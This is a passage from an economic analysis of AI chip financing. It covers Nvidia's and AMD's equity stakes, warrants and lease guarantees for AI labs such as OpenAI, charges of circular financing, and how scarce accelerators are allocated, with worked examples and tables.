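AMD has done the reverse and offered a lab its own shares. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD accelerators, and AMD gave it warrants, or rights to buy up to 160 million AMD shares (about 10% of the company) at a fixed price of one cent each. OpenAI earns these rights in stages. The first stage comes with the first gigawatt, planned for the second half of 2026, and the others as purchases rise to 6 gigawatts. OpenAI must also meet technical and commercial targets, and AMD's share price must pass a series of thresholds up to $600.

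The warrants work as a discount that grows with AMD's share price. Spread evenly, they come to about 27 million shares per gigawatt. At $200 a share, roughly the price just after the announcement, those shares are worth $5.3 billion. If AMD charged $20 billion for a gigawatt of equipment (a guess based on Nvidia's figure for its Hopper generation), OpenAI would in effect get 27% off. At $600 a share, the discount would be $16 billion per gigawatt, or 80% of the assumed price. AMD's existing shareholders could still be pleased with the deal, because a rise from $200 to $600 would make their own shares worth about $640 billion more.

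AMD made a similar agreement with Meta in February 2026, also for up to 6 gigawatts and 160 million shares. If both sets of warrants vest in full, the two customers will own about a sixth of AMD.

Nvidia has received warrants, while AMD has offered them to OpenAI. In the July quarter, Nvidia obtained rights to buy shares in listed companies over the next three to five years, worth $824 million at the end of July. It deferred most of the benefit in its accounts, which suggests that the warrants came with commercial deals. The difference between the two companies reflects bargaining power. Nvidia has too few chips to meet demand, while AMD needs a few well-known buyers to convince others that its chips are a safe choice. Under AMD's offer, OpenAI gets fewer shares if it buys fewer chips than planned. Nvidia's original plan for OpenAI tied the reward to volume in much the same way.

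These warrants could make the chip market more competitive. A large order for AMD's chips gives software developers a reason to support them, and smaller buyers benefit from that support without receiving any warrants. But only a huge customer can get the discount that warrants provide, so a start-up that competes with OpenAI has to pay the ordinary price.

### ASML and Mistral

ASML, which makes lithography machines, led Mistral's funding round in September 2025. It invested €1.3 billion for about 11% of the company and a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, which advises its management. The two companies also agreed to develop uses of AI in ASML's machines and operations.

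ASML has more to gain from its investment in Mistral as a user of AI than as a chip industry supplier, since its machines produce large amounts of measurement data and depend on complicated software. The prospect of higher chip demand explains little of the investment. Labs do not buy lithography machines, and only a small part of Mistral's computing spending would reach ASML after cloud companies, chip designers and TSMC had taken their shares. Any growth in chip demand that Mistral caused would also benefit every other company in the supply chain. The investment did give Europe's best-known AI lab a large European shareholder, at a time when European governments worried about relying on American technology.

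### Information and influence

Private companies usually give large investors regular financial accounts and often forecasts. A chip supplier already hears from its customers how many chips they want. As a shareholder, it may also learn whether those customers can afford them, which helps a company like Nvidia that orders supplies years ahead. But a lab that is designing its own chip has good reason to keep the details from an investor that sells chips.

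Information about rivals is more sensitive. Nvidia owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, and each would benefit from knowing when the others planned to expand or train a new model. Contracts can forbid an investor to pass on such information, but they can't easily stop the investor's own managers from taking it into account. US antitrust law generally bars the same person from sitting on the boards of two competing companies, which limits one way the information could spread. The US government interprets this rule as also covering two people who represent the same investor.

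Nvidia has little formal power over OpenAI or Anthropic. The announced terms of its investments include no board seat, and a stake of 3% or 4% carries few votes. Both labs also have unusual governance structures that limit ordinary shareholders' control. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and a trust whose members own no Anthropic shares can choose most of Anthropic's directors.

All the equity-method investments Nvidia disclosed in July were in companies that fund data centres, so it apparently does not consider itself to have significant influence over any AI lab. This is only suggestive, because labs often sell preferred shares, to which the equity method may not apply even when the investor is influential.

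Nvidia's informal influence is probably greater than its formal influence. A lab that expects to need more money, and more chips during a shortage, will want to stay on good terms with a company that can provide both. But most of that influence comes from the chips, so Nvidia would have it without owning any shares. The labs also order chips from other companies and are working on their own, which suggests that Nvidia's influence has limits.

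### Would Nvidia favour a lab it partly owns?

*Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000), by the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop, distinguishes a shareholder's claim on a company's profits from its control over the company's decisions. For example, a founder with special voting shares may control a company while owning only 5% of it, even if a silent investor owns 20%. The paper mainly studies companies that own shares in direct competitors, but the distinction is just as useful when a supplier owns shares in its customers.

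A silent stake in a lone lab can slightly reduce the double mark-up. In the earlier example, the lone lab buys (100 − w)/2 chips at price w. A supplier that owns a share s of the lab earns w(100 − w)/2 from chips and s(100 − w)²/4 from its stake. It earns the most in total by charging

w = 100(1 − s)/(2 − s).

If the supplier owns 5% of the lab, the chip price falls from 50 to 48.7, the lab sells 25.6 units instead of 25, and users pay 74.4 instead of 75. The supplier lowers its price because it gets back 5% of what the lab saves. The effect is small at this stake, and it disappears when the supplier has no spare chips to sell.

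The worry is that Nvidia will favour labs it partly owns when it decides who gets chips. Suppose a lab earns $10 billion a year from a gigawatt of compute and Nvidia owns 5% of the lab. Nvidia's share of those earnings is $0.5 billion a year, or $2.5 billion if the equipment lasts five years. Selling the equipment brings Nvidia about $40 billion, of which about $30 billion is gross profit, so its share of the lab's earnings is a twelfth of its profit from the sale. Nvidia would need to own 60% of the lab for the two amounts to match.

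On these figures, Nvidia should sell to whoever pays more. If a lab it had no stake in offered 7% more for the same equipment, Nvidia would gain $2.8 billion and give up $2.5 billion.

The stake matters more when Nvidia holds its prices below what buyers would pay, as it seems to do now. Both labs then offer $40 billion, and Nvidia can supply only one of them. It makes the same profit on the equipment either way, so the $2.5 billion from its shares is the only difference between the two choices.

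If favouritism pushed the other lab towards TPUs or its own chips, Nvidia could later lose a sale worth $30 billion in gross profit. A one-in-twelve chance of this would cancel the gain from the stake. The risk is probably higher than one in twelve for a large lab with several suppliers, and lower for a start-up with no alternative supplier. Nvidia therefore has more reason to treat OpenAI and Anthropic evenly than to treat a small newcomer as well as it treats them.

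Changes in a lab's market value could make the stake more important than its yearly earnings suggest. OpenAI's valuation rose from $500 billion in October 2025 to $730 billion four months later, which would have earned the owner of a 5% stake $11.5 billion on paper. If an early delivery of new chips helped a lab gain a lasting lead, its shareholders might benefit by a similar amount. But which delivery would have that effect is hard to predict, and much of a lab's valuation reflects investors' mood.

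A stake would also give Nvidia more reason to help a lab that ran short of money, by lending to it, investing more or waiting longer for payment, because Nvidia would stand to lose its investment as well as future orders. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia was "double exposed" because a fall in AI spending would reduce both its chip sales and the value of the shares it holds. Nvidia could survive losing all $109.7 billion of the shares' value, which equals about five months of net profit at the October quarter's rate, but a collapse in orders would be far more serious.

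Control of a lab would change Nvidia's incentives much more than a larger stake without control. If Nvidia owned 5% of a lab and could dictate its purchases, it could make the lab pay an extra $1 billion for chips. Nvidia would receive the whole $1 billion and bear only $50 million of the lab's loss, while the other shareholders bore the rest. A complete merger would remove this incentive because Nvidia would bear the whole loss. O'Brien and Salop similarly found that a small stake in a competitor, combined with full control, can harm competition more than a merger. A board seat, a veto over the choice of chips or an exclusive supply contract would therefore be stronger evidence of Nvidia's power over a lab than another few billion dollars of ordinary shares.

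### Owning shares in rival labs

An investor that owns parts of several competitors, which economists call common ownership, has less reason to want them to compete hard, because one company's gain is partly another's loss. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018) studied US airlines, whose largest shareholders are often the same investment funds. They estimated that common ownership had raised fares on the average route by 3% to 7%. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone (2022) studied the same industry and concluded that the link between common ownership and fares came from the airlines' market shares, which are part of the usual measure of common ownership, rather than from who owned the airlines. The size of the effect is therefore disputed, as is how a fund with a few percent of an airline would influence its fares.

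Unlike an investment fund, a chip supplier earns much more from selling to the labs than from owning shares in them. Suppose the supplier in the example owns 5% of each of two competing labs and has plenty of chips. It earns 1,667 from chips and 28 from its shares. If the labs merged and it kept 5% of the combined company, its earnings from shares would rise by about 3, to 31, but its chip profit would fall by 417, to 1,250. Even if it could make only 25 chips, the merger would reduce its chip profit by 313 and increase its earnings from shares by 16. Nvidia's stakes in several labs therefore give it almost no reason to want weaker competition between them, so long as it remains mainly a chip company.

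Nvidia's public statements are consistent with this. In August Nvidia (2026) contrasted the previous year, when "one lab alone was driving the buildout", with the several frontier labs now growing at once. The company has an interest in telling investors that its sales no longer depend on one customer, but the example suggests it also has good reason to mean it.

Similar stakes in competing labs also reduce the temptation to favour one of them. Nvidia's investments originally gave it about 3.6% of OpenAI and just under 3% of Anthropic. At those percentages, if each lab earned $10 billion a year from a gigawatt, moving a gigawatt from Anthropic to OpenAI would raise Nvidia's share of their earnings by only about $70 million a year. If the gigawatt came from a lab in which Nvidia owned nothing, the increase would be about $360 million. Any bias from these shares should therefore work mostly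 against labs in which Nvidia has not invested, including those too new to have received its money.

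## Guarantees and leases for the labs' data centres

Selling shares gives a lab cash, but a large data centre also needs a tenant who can promise to pay rent for fifteen or twenty years. Few landlords or lenders will accept that promise from a young lab alone. Nvidia has therefore begun to offer credit support, agreeing to cover part of a customer's obligations if the customer defaults. Its guarantees came to at most $118 billion in October 2026, of which $105 billion was for one OpenAI site in Ohio.

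### Why a lab needs a guarantor

A developer usually borrows most of the cost of a data centre and repays the loan from the rent, so its lenders study the tenant as closely as the building. Rating agencies grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay. Insurers and pension funds, which have the most money to lend for twenty years, mostly keep to the upper grades, known as investment grade. OpenAI has no investment-grade rating. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress told investors that the frontier labs were "growing faster than what their balance sheets and credit profiles can support".

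Strong and weak borrowers pay very different interest rates. In June 2026 Nvidia borrowed $3 billion for 20 years at about 5.6%. Parekh reported that in October investors wanted more than 15% a year to hold the bonds of the neocloud CoreWeave. That was during a sell-off, so the usual gap is probably smaller.

By Huang's figures, everything in a data centre except Nvidia's equipment costs about $20 billion per gigawatt, or $85 billion for the 4.25 gigawatts that OpenAI is leasing in Ohio. Repaying $85 billion over 20 years costs $7.4 billion a year at 6% interest and $9.3 billion at 9%. A guarantee that lowered the rate from 9% to 6% would therefore save $1.9 billion a year, and without a guarantee lenders might not make the loan at all.

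### The Ohio agreement

In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee part of OpenAI's payments for the PORTS-Pike data centre campus in Pike County, Ohio, up to a total of $105 billion. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will build, own and operate the campus. OpenAI will lease the buildings for 20 years, with 4.25 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. In return for the guarantee, the site will host only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions, and Nvidia gets a stake in SB Energy.

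SB Energy plans nine phases of construction. Nvidia expects the first to finish in its fiscal 2029, which begins in February 2028. The guarantee for each phase generally starts when OpenAI's lease on it does, so Nvidia owes nothing if SB Energy never completes a building. SB Energy and its lenders bear that risk. Nvidia's exposure grows as more phases open and shrinks as each lease runs down, so it may never reach the full $105 billion.

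Nvidia pays only after certain defaults by OpenAI. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings*, described the order of events from a filing that Nvidia made on 17 August:

1. OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent.
2. SB Energy tries to find another tenant at the same price.
3. If it can't, it tries to sell the site.
4. Nvidia pays what is still missing, up to the cap.
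5. OpenAI owes Nvidia whatever Nvidia has paid.

OpenAI's duty to repay is useful to Nvidia if OpenAI is short of cash for a year or two, but worth much less if OpenAI is insolvent, because Nvidia would then compete with other creditors for whatever was left.

The guarantees end when the leases do, or earlier if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. Nvidia thus carries the risk only while OpenAI's credit is too weak for lenders to accept without a guarantee.

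### Does Nvidia guarantee the rent or the buildings?

Dina called the arrangement a residual value guarantee, a promise that an asset will still be worth a set amount, as in many car leases. Under such a guarantee, Nvidia would be backing the value of the buildings, not OpenAI's rent. Nvidia's quarterly report, filed nine days later, describes guarantees that cover only "defined portions of lease and power payments" and take effect if the tenant defaults.

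The two descriptions are consistent because a default by OpenAI triggers the guarantee, while the site's value only determines how much Nvidia owes. Suppose the guarantee on one phase covers $10 billion of payments. If OpenAI defaults and SB Energy recovers $7 billion of that by selling the site, Nvidia owes $3 billion. If the site's value falls by the same amount while OpenAI keeps paying, Nvidia owes nothing, whereas an ordinary residual value guarantee would pay out when the lease ended. Nvidia has therefore guaranteed part of OpenAI's rent and power bills.

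As Nvidia stresses, it has not guaranteed the full cost of the site or everything OpenAI owes. But the cap on its guarantee is high, at about $25 billion per gigawatt, which is more than the $20 billion that Huang's figures leave for everything besides Nvidia's equipment. Twenty years of rent and power payments include interest, electricity and the landlord's profit, which probably explains the difference.

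### How $250 billion became $105 billion

The Wall Street Journal reported in late July that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion for the Ohio project, and Nvidia's shares fell 5%. Three weeks later the Journal reported that Nvidia would at first cover only about half of the site because investors were concerned about its exposure (Dina, *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI*, 2026). Reports after Huang's departure gave Kress, the finance chief, much of the credit for the cut (Technopolis News, *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply*, 2026). The two accounts may both be right, since investors take such concerns to the finance chief.

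Much of the reduction is a postponement, because Nvidia holds an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts as the site grows. At the same rate per gigawatt, that would add $94 billion and bring the total to $199 billion. Nvidia alone decides whether to use the option, so it can first wait to see whether OpenAI's business holds up.

The guarantee also does not cover the chips, which cost more than the buildings. Dina reported that a separate agreement to finance OpenAI's chip purchases could total $350 billion across the full project. Nvidia would help arrange this money without guaranteeing all of it.

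### Is the guarantee a good bet for Nvidia?

At $40 billion per gigawatt, filling 4.25 gigawatts with one generation of equipment brings Nvidia $170 billion in sales. Nvidia expects a gross margin of at least 72% in fiscal 2028. At 72%, the gross profit on those sales would be about $122 billion.

The table compares this profit with Nvidia's expected loss, which is the chance of default multiplied by the amount Nvidia would then pay. In the long-run records of the rating agency S&P, about a tenth of companies rated BB, just below investment grade, have defaulted within ten years, compared with about a quarter of those rated B, the next grade down, and about half of those rated CCC. In the middle columns, Nvidia pays the whole $105 billion. In the last two, SB Energy recovers enough from a new tenant or a sale that Nvidia pays only 40% of that amount.

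| Chance of default | Expected loss, full payment ($ billion) | Share of sales that must be extra | Expected loss, 40% payment ($ billion) | Share of sales that must be extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.5 | 9% | 4.2 | 3% |
| 25% | 26.3 | 21% | 10.5 | 9% |
| 50% | 52.5 | 43% | 21.0 | 17% |

Nvidia gains only the profit on "extra" sales, those it would not have made without the guarantee, because OpenAI would have bought many Nvidia chips anyway. If half of the $170 billion is extra, the guarantee pays for itself unless the chance of a default that makes Nvidia pay the full amount exceeds 58%. If only a fifth is extra, that threshold falls to 23%, which is roughly the share of B-rated companies that default within ten years.

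Nobody outside the two companies can know the true share, but a fifth to a half seems a reasonable guess given the timing. A guarantee for a site that opened during the chip shortage would add almost nothing to Nvidia's sales, but the Ohio buildings open after January 2028, the earliest that Nvidia expects the shortage to end. By then chips may be easier to get, and Nvidia's sales may depend more on which customers have powered buildings to put them in. OpenAI will also have more alternatives through its orders from AMD and Broadcom, so a site closed to both suppliers is worth a lot to Nvidia even if OpenAI's total spending stays the same.

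These figures leave out later generations of equipment. Nvidia expects several upgrades over 20 years, each with about 1.5 million GPUs, and the profit on a second round would make the cost of the guarantee small by comparison.

They also treat a default as an isolated event. OpenAI would be most likely to default when demand for AI was weak, and SB Energy would then struggle to find another tenant. Nvidia's other sales would be falling too, along with the value of its OpenAI shares. If the site remained closed to other suppliers' chips after a default, a company that relied on TPUs could not take it over, and Nvidia would have a larger shortfall to cover. The last two columns are therefore probably too optimistic about a default that happens when AI demand is weak.

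### Capacity promises, leases and outside money

Neoclouds often rent computing to many small customers on short contracts, but lenders want one large tenant committed for years. Nvidia addresses this by promising to rent some of the capacity itself. It had made $36 billion of these promises by July 2026, with payments spread from fiscal 2028 into the 2030s.

Suppose Nvidia promises a neocloud $400 million a year for part of a new data centre. If other customers offer $600 million for the same capacity, the neocloud can cancel Nvidia's booking and sell to them. Nvidia then pays nothing and may receive a share of the neocloud's revenue, perhaps $50 million of the extra $200 million. If the market price falls to $250 million, the neocloud holds Nvidia to its promise, and Nvidia pays $150 million more than the capacity is worth. The amounts are invented, but the structure follows Nvidia's description.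 The neocloud has a put option, a right to sell at a fixed price, and Nvidia's share of revenue compensates it for granting that right.

When Nvidia has to pay for a neocloud's unsold capacity, it can use that capacity for its own research, so it doesn't lose the whole amount. It already has $29 billion of cloud commitments for developing its own models and software. But it would receive the most capacity when computing was cheapest and it had the least need to book in advance. Kress, though, likes to point out that "we get paid twice", once for the hardware and again from the rent.

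Nvidia has taken on a more direct obligation by signing leases itself. By July it had committed $20 billion to leases on data centres that it plans to hand over to other companies. The leases run for about fifteen years, starting in fiscal 2028 or 2029. Nvidia is the tenant until it finds someone else, so it could end up paying rent if demand is lower than expected, whereas under a guarantee it pays only if a tenant fails. Older guarantees for neoclouds' leases add $3.5 billion of exposure, against which the neoclouds have set aside $712 million.

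The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* adds these promises to Nvidia's direct investments in cloud companies. The total is right, but most of it has little to do with neoclouds. Parekh counts $164.5 billion of guarantees and commitments and about $7 billion of shares. The $164.5 billion matches the sum of the items in Nvidia's accounts, but $105 billion of it is the Ohio guarantee for OpenAI, which leaves at most $60 billion for neoclouds.

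Nvidia would like other investors to carry more of the risk. In August it announced plans with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise over $500 billion for AI computing. If this money paid for complete data centres at $60 billion per gigawatt, it would cover about 8 gigawatts and bring Nvidia some $330 billion in sales. The $500 billion is still a target, because Nvidia described the plans as "subject to definitive agreements".

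The protection these platforms would give Nvidia depends on who takes the first losses. If a lab stopped paying and the outside investors bore the whole shortfall, Nvidia would lose only a customer, but if the investors insisted on a guarantee from Nvidia, it would take back most of the risk. Kress said that labs needing help from Nvidia's balance sheet would provide about a quarter of its business in the following year. On Nvidia's forecasts, that is around $180 billion of sales.

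### The charge of circular financing

Critics call these deals circular because Nvidia provides money or credit to customers that then buy its chips.

Suppose Nvidia pays a lab one dollar for new shares. If the lab spends 60 cents of it on cloud computing, a typical proportion, and half of that ends up paying for Nvidia's equipment, Nvidia gets back 30 cents in revenue and, at a 75% margin, about 22 cents in gross profit. The sales alone leave Nvidia about 78 cents short, so the deal makes sense only if the shares are worth at least that much.

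This can still make Nvidia's growth look better, because the 30 cents counts as revenue, while the dollar Nvidia paid for the shares is recorded as an investment and does not reduce its profit. Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on shares in the nine months to October. If all of that had gone to labs and 30 cents of each dollar had come back at once, the returned money would account for about $17 billion, or 6%, of Nvidia's revenue for the period. The true figure must be lower, because labs received only part of the money.

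Nvidia pays nothing up front when it gives a guarantee. Lenders finance the building because Nvidia has guaranteed part of the rent, and other investors pay Nvidia for the chips. OpenAI pays the rent with money from its users, and the landlord uses the rent to repay the lenders. Nvidia has to contribute only if users don't pay enough. It then gives back part of what it earned, perhaps years after it reported the sale. Guarantees can therefore support far more sales per dollar of Nvidia's cash than share purchases can, but their risk is easier to overlook.

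Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers grew 13% in a quarter, while sales to its other data centre customers grew 25%. In August, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz argued that Nvidia was financing the faster-growing group (Tunguz, 2026). As evidence, he cited $581 billion of commitments, guarantees, leases and shareholdings, and noted that customers were taking an average of 60 days to pay, up from 45. The slower payments amount to about $16 billion of additional credit at any one time. Kress attributed them to large purchases by customers with investment-grade ratings, who are the least likely to default. Nearly half of the $581 billion consists of Nvidia's own orders for parts and manufacturing capacity, which expose it to a fall in demand but do not finance its customers.

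Another objection is that a guarantee from Nvidia gives lenders less reason to ask whether OpenAI can pay for 20 years. Dina noted that lenders to the Ohio project were "being asked to price the debt against Nvidia's". Kress said that independent investors still judge every deal on its merits. The cap preserves some incentive to check, because lenders lose money once the shortfall exceeds it.

Kress anticipated the charge in August and rejected it. She argued that the labs' customers were real, that the investments were a small fraction of Nvidia's free cash flow, and that Nvidia's risk was limited because other customers could use the same equipment if a lab dropped out. The last argument is convincing if one lab fails while the others are still short of chips. But being able to move the equipment to other customers offers little protection if all the labs run into trouble together, which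 is the case a lender to the whole industry has to worry about most.

### Telecom equipment makers around 2000

Critics usually cite the telecom boom of the late 1990s as a precedent. New telephone and internet companies were building networks faster than they could pay for them, and the equipment makers Lucent, Nortel and Cisco lent them money to buy more equipment. Lucent's promises of customer financing peaked at around $8 billion in 2000, about a quarter of its annual revenue. Then the new companies found too few paying users, and investors stopped funding them. Dozens went bankrupt, and the suppliers lost these customers along with the money they had lent them.

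Lucent's dealings with Winstar, a wireless internet company, show how such lending can go wrong. In 1998 Lucent agreed to finance up to $2 billion of Winstar's purchases. Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, owing Lucent more than $700 million. A US court later found that Lucent had used its power as lender to make Winstar buy equipment it did not need, often near the end of a quarter, so that Lucent could report the revenue. The court ordered Lucent to return a $188 million repayment, with interest, to Winstar's estate.

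Nvidia's position is safer in some respects. Much of the fibre telecom companies laid in those years went unused for a long time, whereas Kress says cloud companies are using all of their Nvidia chips. Nvidia is also short of supply, so it doesn't need to push unwanted equipment on customers to meet quarterly targets. Its profits are also far larger. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in the October quarter alone, while Lucent's best annual profit was below $5 billion, less than its promises to customers.

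Relative to sales, however, Nvidia has promised more than Lucent did. Its guarantees, capacity promises and leases for others come to about $174 billion, using the latest figure for each, or around 40% of the revenue it expects for the current fiscal year. These promises last much longer than a typical equipment loan, so they depend on how the AI industry looks in the 2030s and 2040s. Chips also lose their value faster than fibre. A network laid in 2000 was still useful ten years later, by which age an accelerator would be obsolete.

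### What a fall in AI revenue would do

Suppose AI users sharply cut their spending in 2029, after several of the Ohio phases had opened. OpenAI would probably try to renegotiate its leases before it defaulted, and Nvidia might accept fewer chip orders or put in more money to prevent a claim on its guarantee. If OpenAI did default, SB Energy would be looking for a new tenant at the old rent while other landlords were cutting theirs. Neoclouds would hold Nvidia to its capacity promises, and companies that had planned to take over Nvidia's leases might back out.

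The full $174 billion equals only about eight months of Nvidia's profit at the October quarter's rate, and it could not all fall due at once. Nvidia could also save cash by buying back fewer shares. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in that quarter and had approval for another $227 billion of buybacks, according to its earnings release.

But in a slump Nvidia would not be earning at that rate. Its orders to suppliers are the bigger exposure. Shilov reported in November that its commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion, most of it for supplies. If sales fell, Nvidia would still have to pay for memory it no longer wanted, and any claims from landlords would be harder to absorb. Nvidia would probably survive this, but neoclouds that needed its support to borrow might not. Their failure would put many used accelerators on the market, which would depress the price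 of new ones.

### Since the autumn sell-off

Investors acted on some of these fears in October 2026, when shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and the neocloud IREN fell 15% to 20% in a week and CoreWeave's borrowing costs rose to the level that Parekh reported. A neocloud paying 15% interest can hardly build without help, so Nvidia's support became both more valuable and riskier to give. The Information described Nvidia as "something of a central bank" for these companies, although Nvidia, unlike a central bank, can't create money in a crisis and has to earn or borrow it.

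Nvidia's maximum exposure under guarantees rose by $9.5 billion over the October quarter, from $108.5 billion to $118 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). In August Kress had promised credit support to a second, unnamed lab for nearly 2 gigawatts. Support on the Ohio terms would have added almost $50 billion, so either the second lab's terms expose Nvidia to much less or Nvidia had not yet signed most of that deal.

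EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reported that Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by 25 October. This is reassuring about the older neocloud leases but is not evidence about Ohio, where no guarantee can take effect before the first lease starts.

Kress told analysts on 17 November that Nvidia was taking "a very strong look" at which companies it would help to finance. She also said that its support applies only once a project's financing, land, power and chip purchases are under way, and called this a clarification of existing terms. A neocloud therefore has to find a site and willing lenders before Nvidia's support applies, and the neoclouds that need that support least can do this most easily.

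## How scarce chips are shared out

A lab or neocloud with a site and willing lenders still needs chips, and Nvidia cannot supply everyone who wants them. Nvidia charges less than the price at which demand would match supply, so it has to decide who waits. TSMC and the memory makers make the same kind of decision about Nvidia and its competitors.

### The size of the shortage

In August 2026, Nvidia forecast 70% sales growth for fiscal 2028. For every $100 of equipment customers bought in fiscal 2027, Nvidia could supply $170 in fiscal 2028, but customers' own forecasts came to $200, so Nvidia could meet 85% of demand. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia demand nearly doubles as supply meets only 70%*, apparently mistook the growth rate for the share of demand that Nvidia could meet. If Nvidia met only 70% of demand while growing by 70%, demand would be 2.4 times fiscal 2027 sales rather than double.

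Kress said, somewhat ambiguously, that forecasts pointed to "our growth doubling", and the Morgan Stanley analyst Joe Moore took her to mean growth of 100%. Huang answered Moore without correcting him, but later said that growth without supply limits would be "a lot higher". So 85% is the best reading of what Nvidia told investors, but the true share could be lower.

Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, put Nvidia's unmet demand at more than $100 billion. Analysts at the time expected Nvidia to sell $411 billion in fiscal 2027, which makes the gap about $123 billion.

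Nvidia's November forecast of about 75% growth starts from a higher base. Oreskovic (2026), in *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*, reported that Nvidia expected revenue of $130 billion in the quarter to January. That would bring revenue to about $424 billion in fiscal 2027 and about $741 billion in fiscal 2028, the latter about $40 billion more than the August forecast implied. If customers still want to double their purchases, Nvidia can now meet 87.5% of demand. On 1 December, nine days after Nvidia's board reinstated Huang as chief executive, Kress said that demand still exceeded supply, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026).

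For ordinary companies, the shortage mainly means long waits. A director at a large reseller told Martin that business customers might wait eight to twelve months for their equipment. Waits also vary by seller. Another reseller said that some server makers were quoting 12 to 16 weeks, while Supermicro, which had taken the risk of buying stock in advance, could ship certain models in about two weeks.

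### Why Nvidia rations instead of charging more

In textbook economics, a seller that is short of supply would raise its price until customers wanted only what it could deliver. If a 1% rise in price reduced orders by about 1%, Nvidia would need to charge nearly 18% more to cut demand from 100 units to 85. On $741 billion of sales, that would add $130 billion a year, almost all of it profit.

But higher prices would push large customers towards other chips. At the margin Nvidia expects, its gross profit in fiscal 2028 would be about $537 billion. If higher prices reduced its sales by 8% for three years, the lost profit would cancel the gain. That could easily happen, because a company that has paid to design its own chip will probably keep using it after the shortage ends.

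Customers may also resent a seller that takes full advantage of a shortage. In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked people about a hardware store that raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm, and 82% called it unfair. Cloud companies presumably care less about fairness than shoppers do, but they deal with Nvidia year after year, and a very high price in one shortage would give them a reason to prepare for the next.

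Steady prices also help customers plan. Huang said in August that buyers often have to secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead, and it is hard for them to arrange loans without knowing roughly what the equipment will cost. Nvidia tells its regulator that its prices generally don't follow short-term changes in its costs.

If Nvidia auctioned its chips, most would probably go to a few hyperscalers, which have the most cash and also design competing chips. Rationing lets Nvidia keep smaller customers that might otherwise drop out.

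If buyers would pay 18% more than Nvidia charges, a customer that buys $1 billion of chips at Nvidia's price receives a hidden gain of about $180 million. Resellers and cloud providers can collect this gain by charging their own customers more, and Martin's interviewees described fast-rising prices for complete systems. Nvidia can therefore do a customer a large favour by delivering on time, without offering a discount that other customers might hear about and demand.

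### What can put a customer first

The simplest rule is to fill orders by the date they were placed. This is easy to defend, but it favors companies that can predict their needs years ahead. A start-up whose product suddenly becomes popular has to wait behind earlier orders.

Nvidia also considers whether the customer can use the chips. Huang told investors in February 2024 that Nvidia did its best to "allocate fairly" and saw no sense in sending chips to a data centre that wasn't ready. Even the largest buyers can lack ready data centres. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2025 that Microsoft had chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in because it lacked powered buildings for them.

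Hyperscalers do well under a readiness rule. In August Kress expected other customers to provide most of the growth in Nvidia's next quarter, but hyperscalers provided about 60% of the increase in data centre sales. Nvidia had begun shipping Vera Rubin that quarter, and Kerravala reports that hyperscalers put the new systems into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. The guarantees described in the previous section also affect who will be ready later. Nvidia helped OpenAI secure a site in Ohio, which makes it more likely that OpenAI can take delivery in 2028.

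Paying in advance shows that a buyer is serious, but it costs weak borrowers far more than strong ones. A neocloud that borrows at 15% and pays for $1 billion of equipment a year before delivery would owe $150 million in interest for that year. A hyperscaler that borrows at 5% and pays for the same equipment 90 days after delivery would save about $12 million compared with paying on delivery.

Nvidia can also favour customers whose success helps it in other ways, for example by sending them new products first. Nebius was to receive the first Groq 3 LPX systems, which produce tokens very quickly. Oracle's cloud and SpaceX's AI business were among the first to get Nvidia's stand-alone Vera processors, and Amazon followed soon after. Nvidia owns shares in Nebius and SpaceX, which makes the choice look suspicious, but early customers also have to be willing to test an unfamiliar product. Oracle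 and Amazon received early processors even though neither is in Nvidia's portfolio of AI start-ups.

The labs that Nvidia helps to finance seem likely to get a growing share of its output. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Projects 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth* (2026) reports Kress's estimate that major frontier labs will account for about 15% of data centre revenue in 2026, or roughly $59 billion. She expects labs that need Nvidia's financial backing to bring in about $180 billion the following year. The two groups may not match exactly, but if they are close, the labs' purchases will triple while everyone else's grow by about half. In a shortage, some of the labs' additional chips would otherwise have gone to other customers.

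### Three buyers and 85 units

The allocation rule can matter more to a small buyer than the size of the shortage. Suppose buyer A wants 50 units, B wants 30 and C wants 20, and the supplier has 85. Under a pro rata rule, each buyer gets 85% of their order. The alternatives in the table fill the largest or the smallest orders first.

| Rule | A (wants 50) | B (wants 30) | C (wants 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
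| Pro rata | 42.5 | 25.5 | 17 |
| Largest first | 50 | 30 | 5 |
| Smallest first | 35 | 30 | 20 |

If the supplier serves the largest orders first, C bears the whole shortage and gets a quarter of what it wanted. A start-up in that position might be unable to train a competitive model. If the supplier serves the smallest orders first, A gets 15 fewer units than it wanted but still has more than anyone else, so the shortage may only delay its work.

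Buyers can manipulate a pro rata rule by ordering more than they need. If C orders 24.6 units instead of 20, it gets the 20 it needs, while A's allocation falls to 40.6 and B's to 24.4. A and B then have a reason to exaggerate as well. If all three order twice what they need, each gets the same number of chips as if all had ordered honestly, but the supplier sees demand for 200 units and a shortage of 115.

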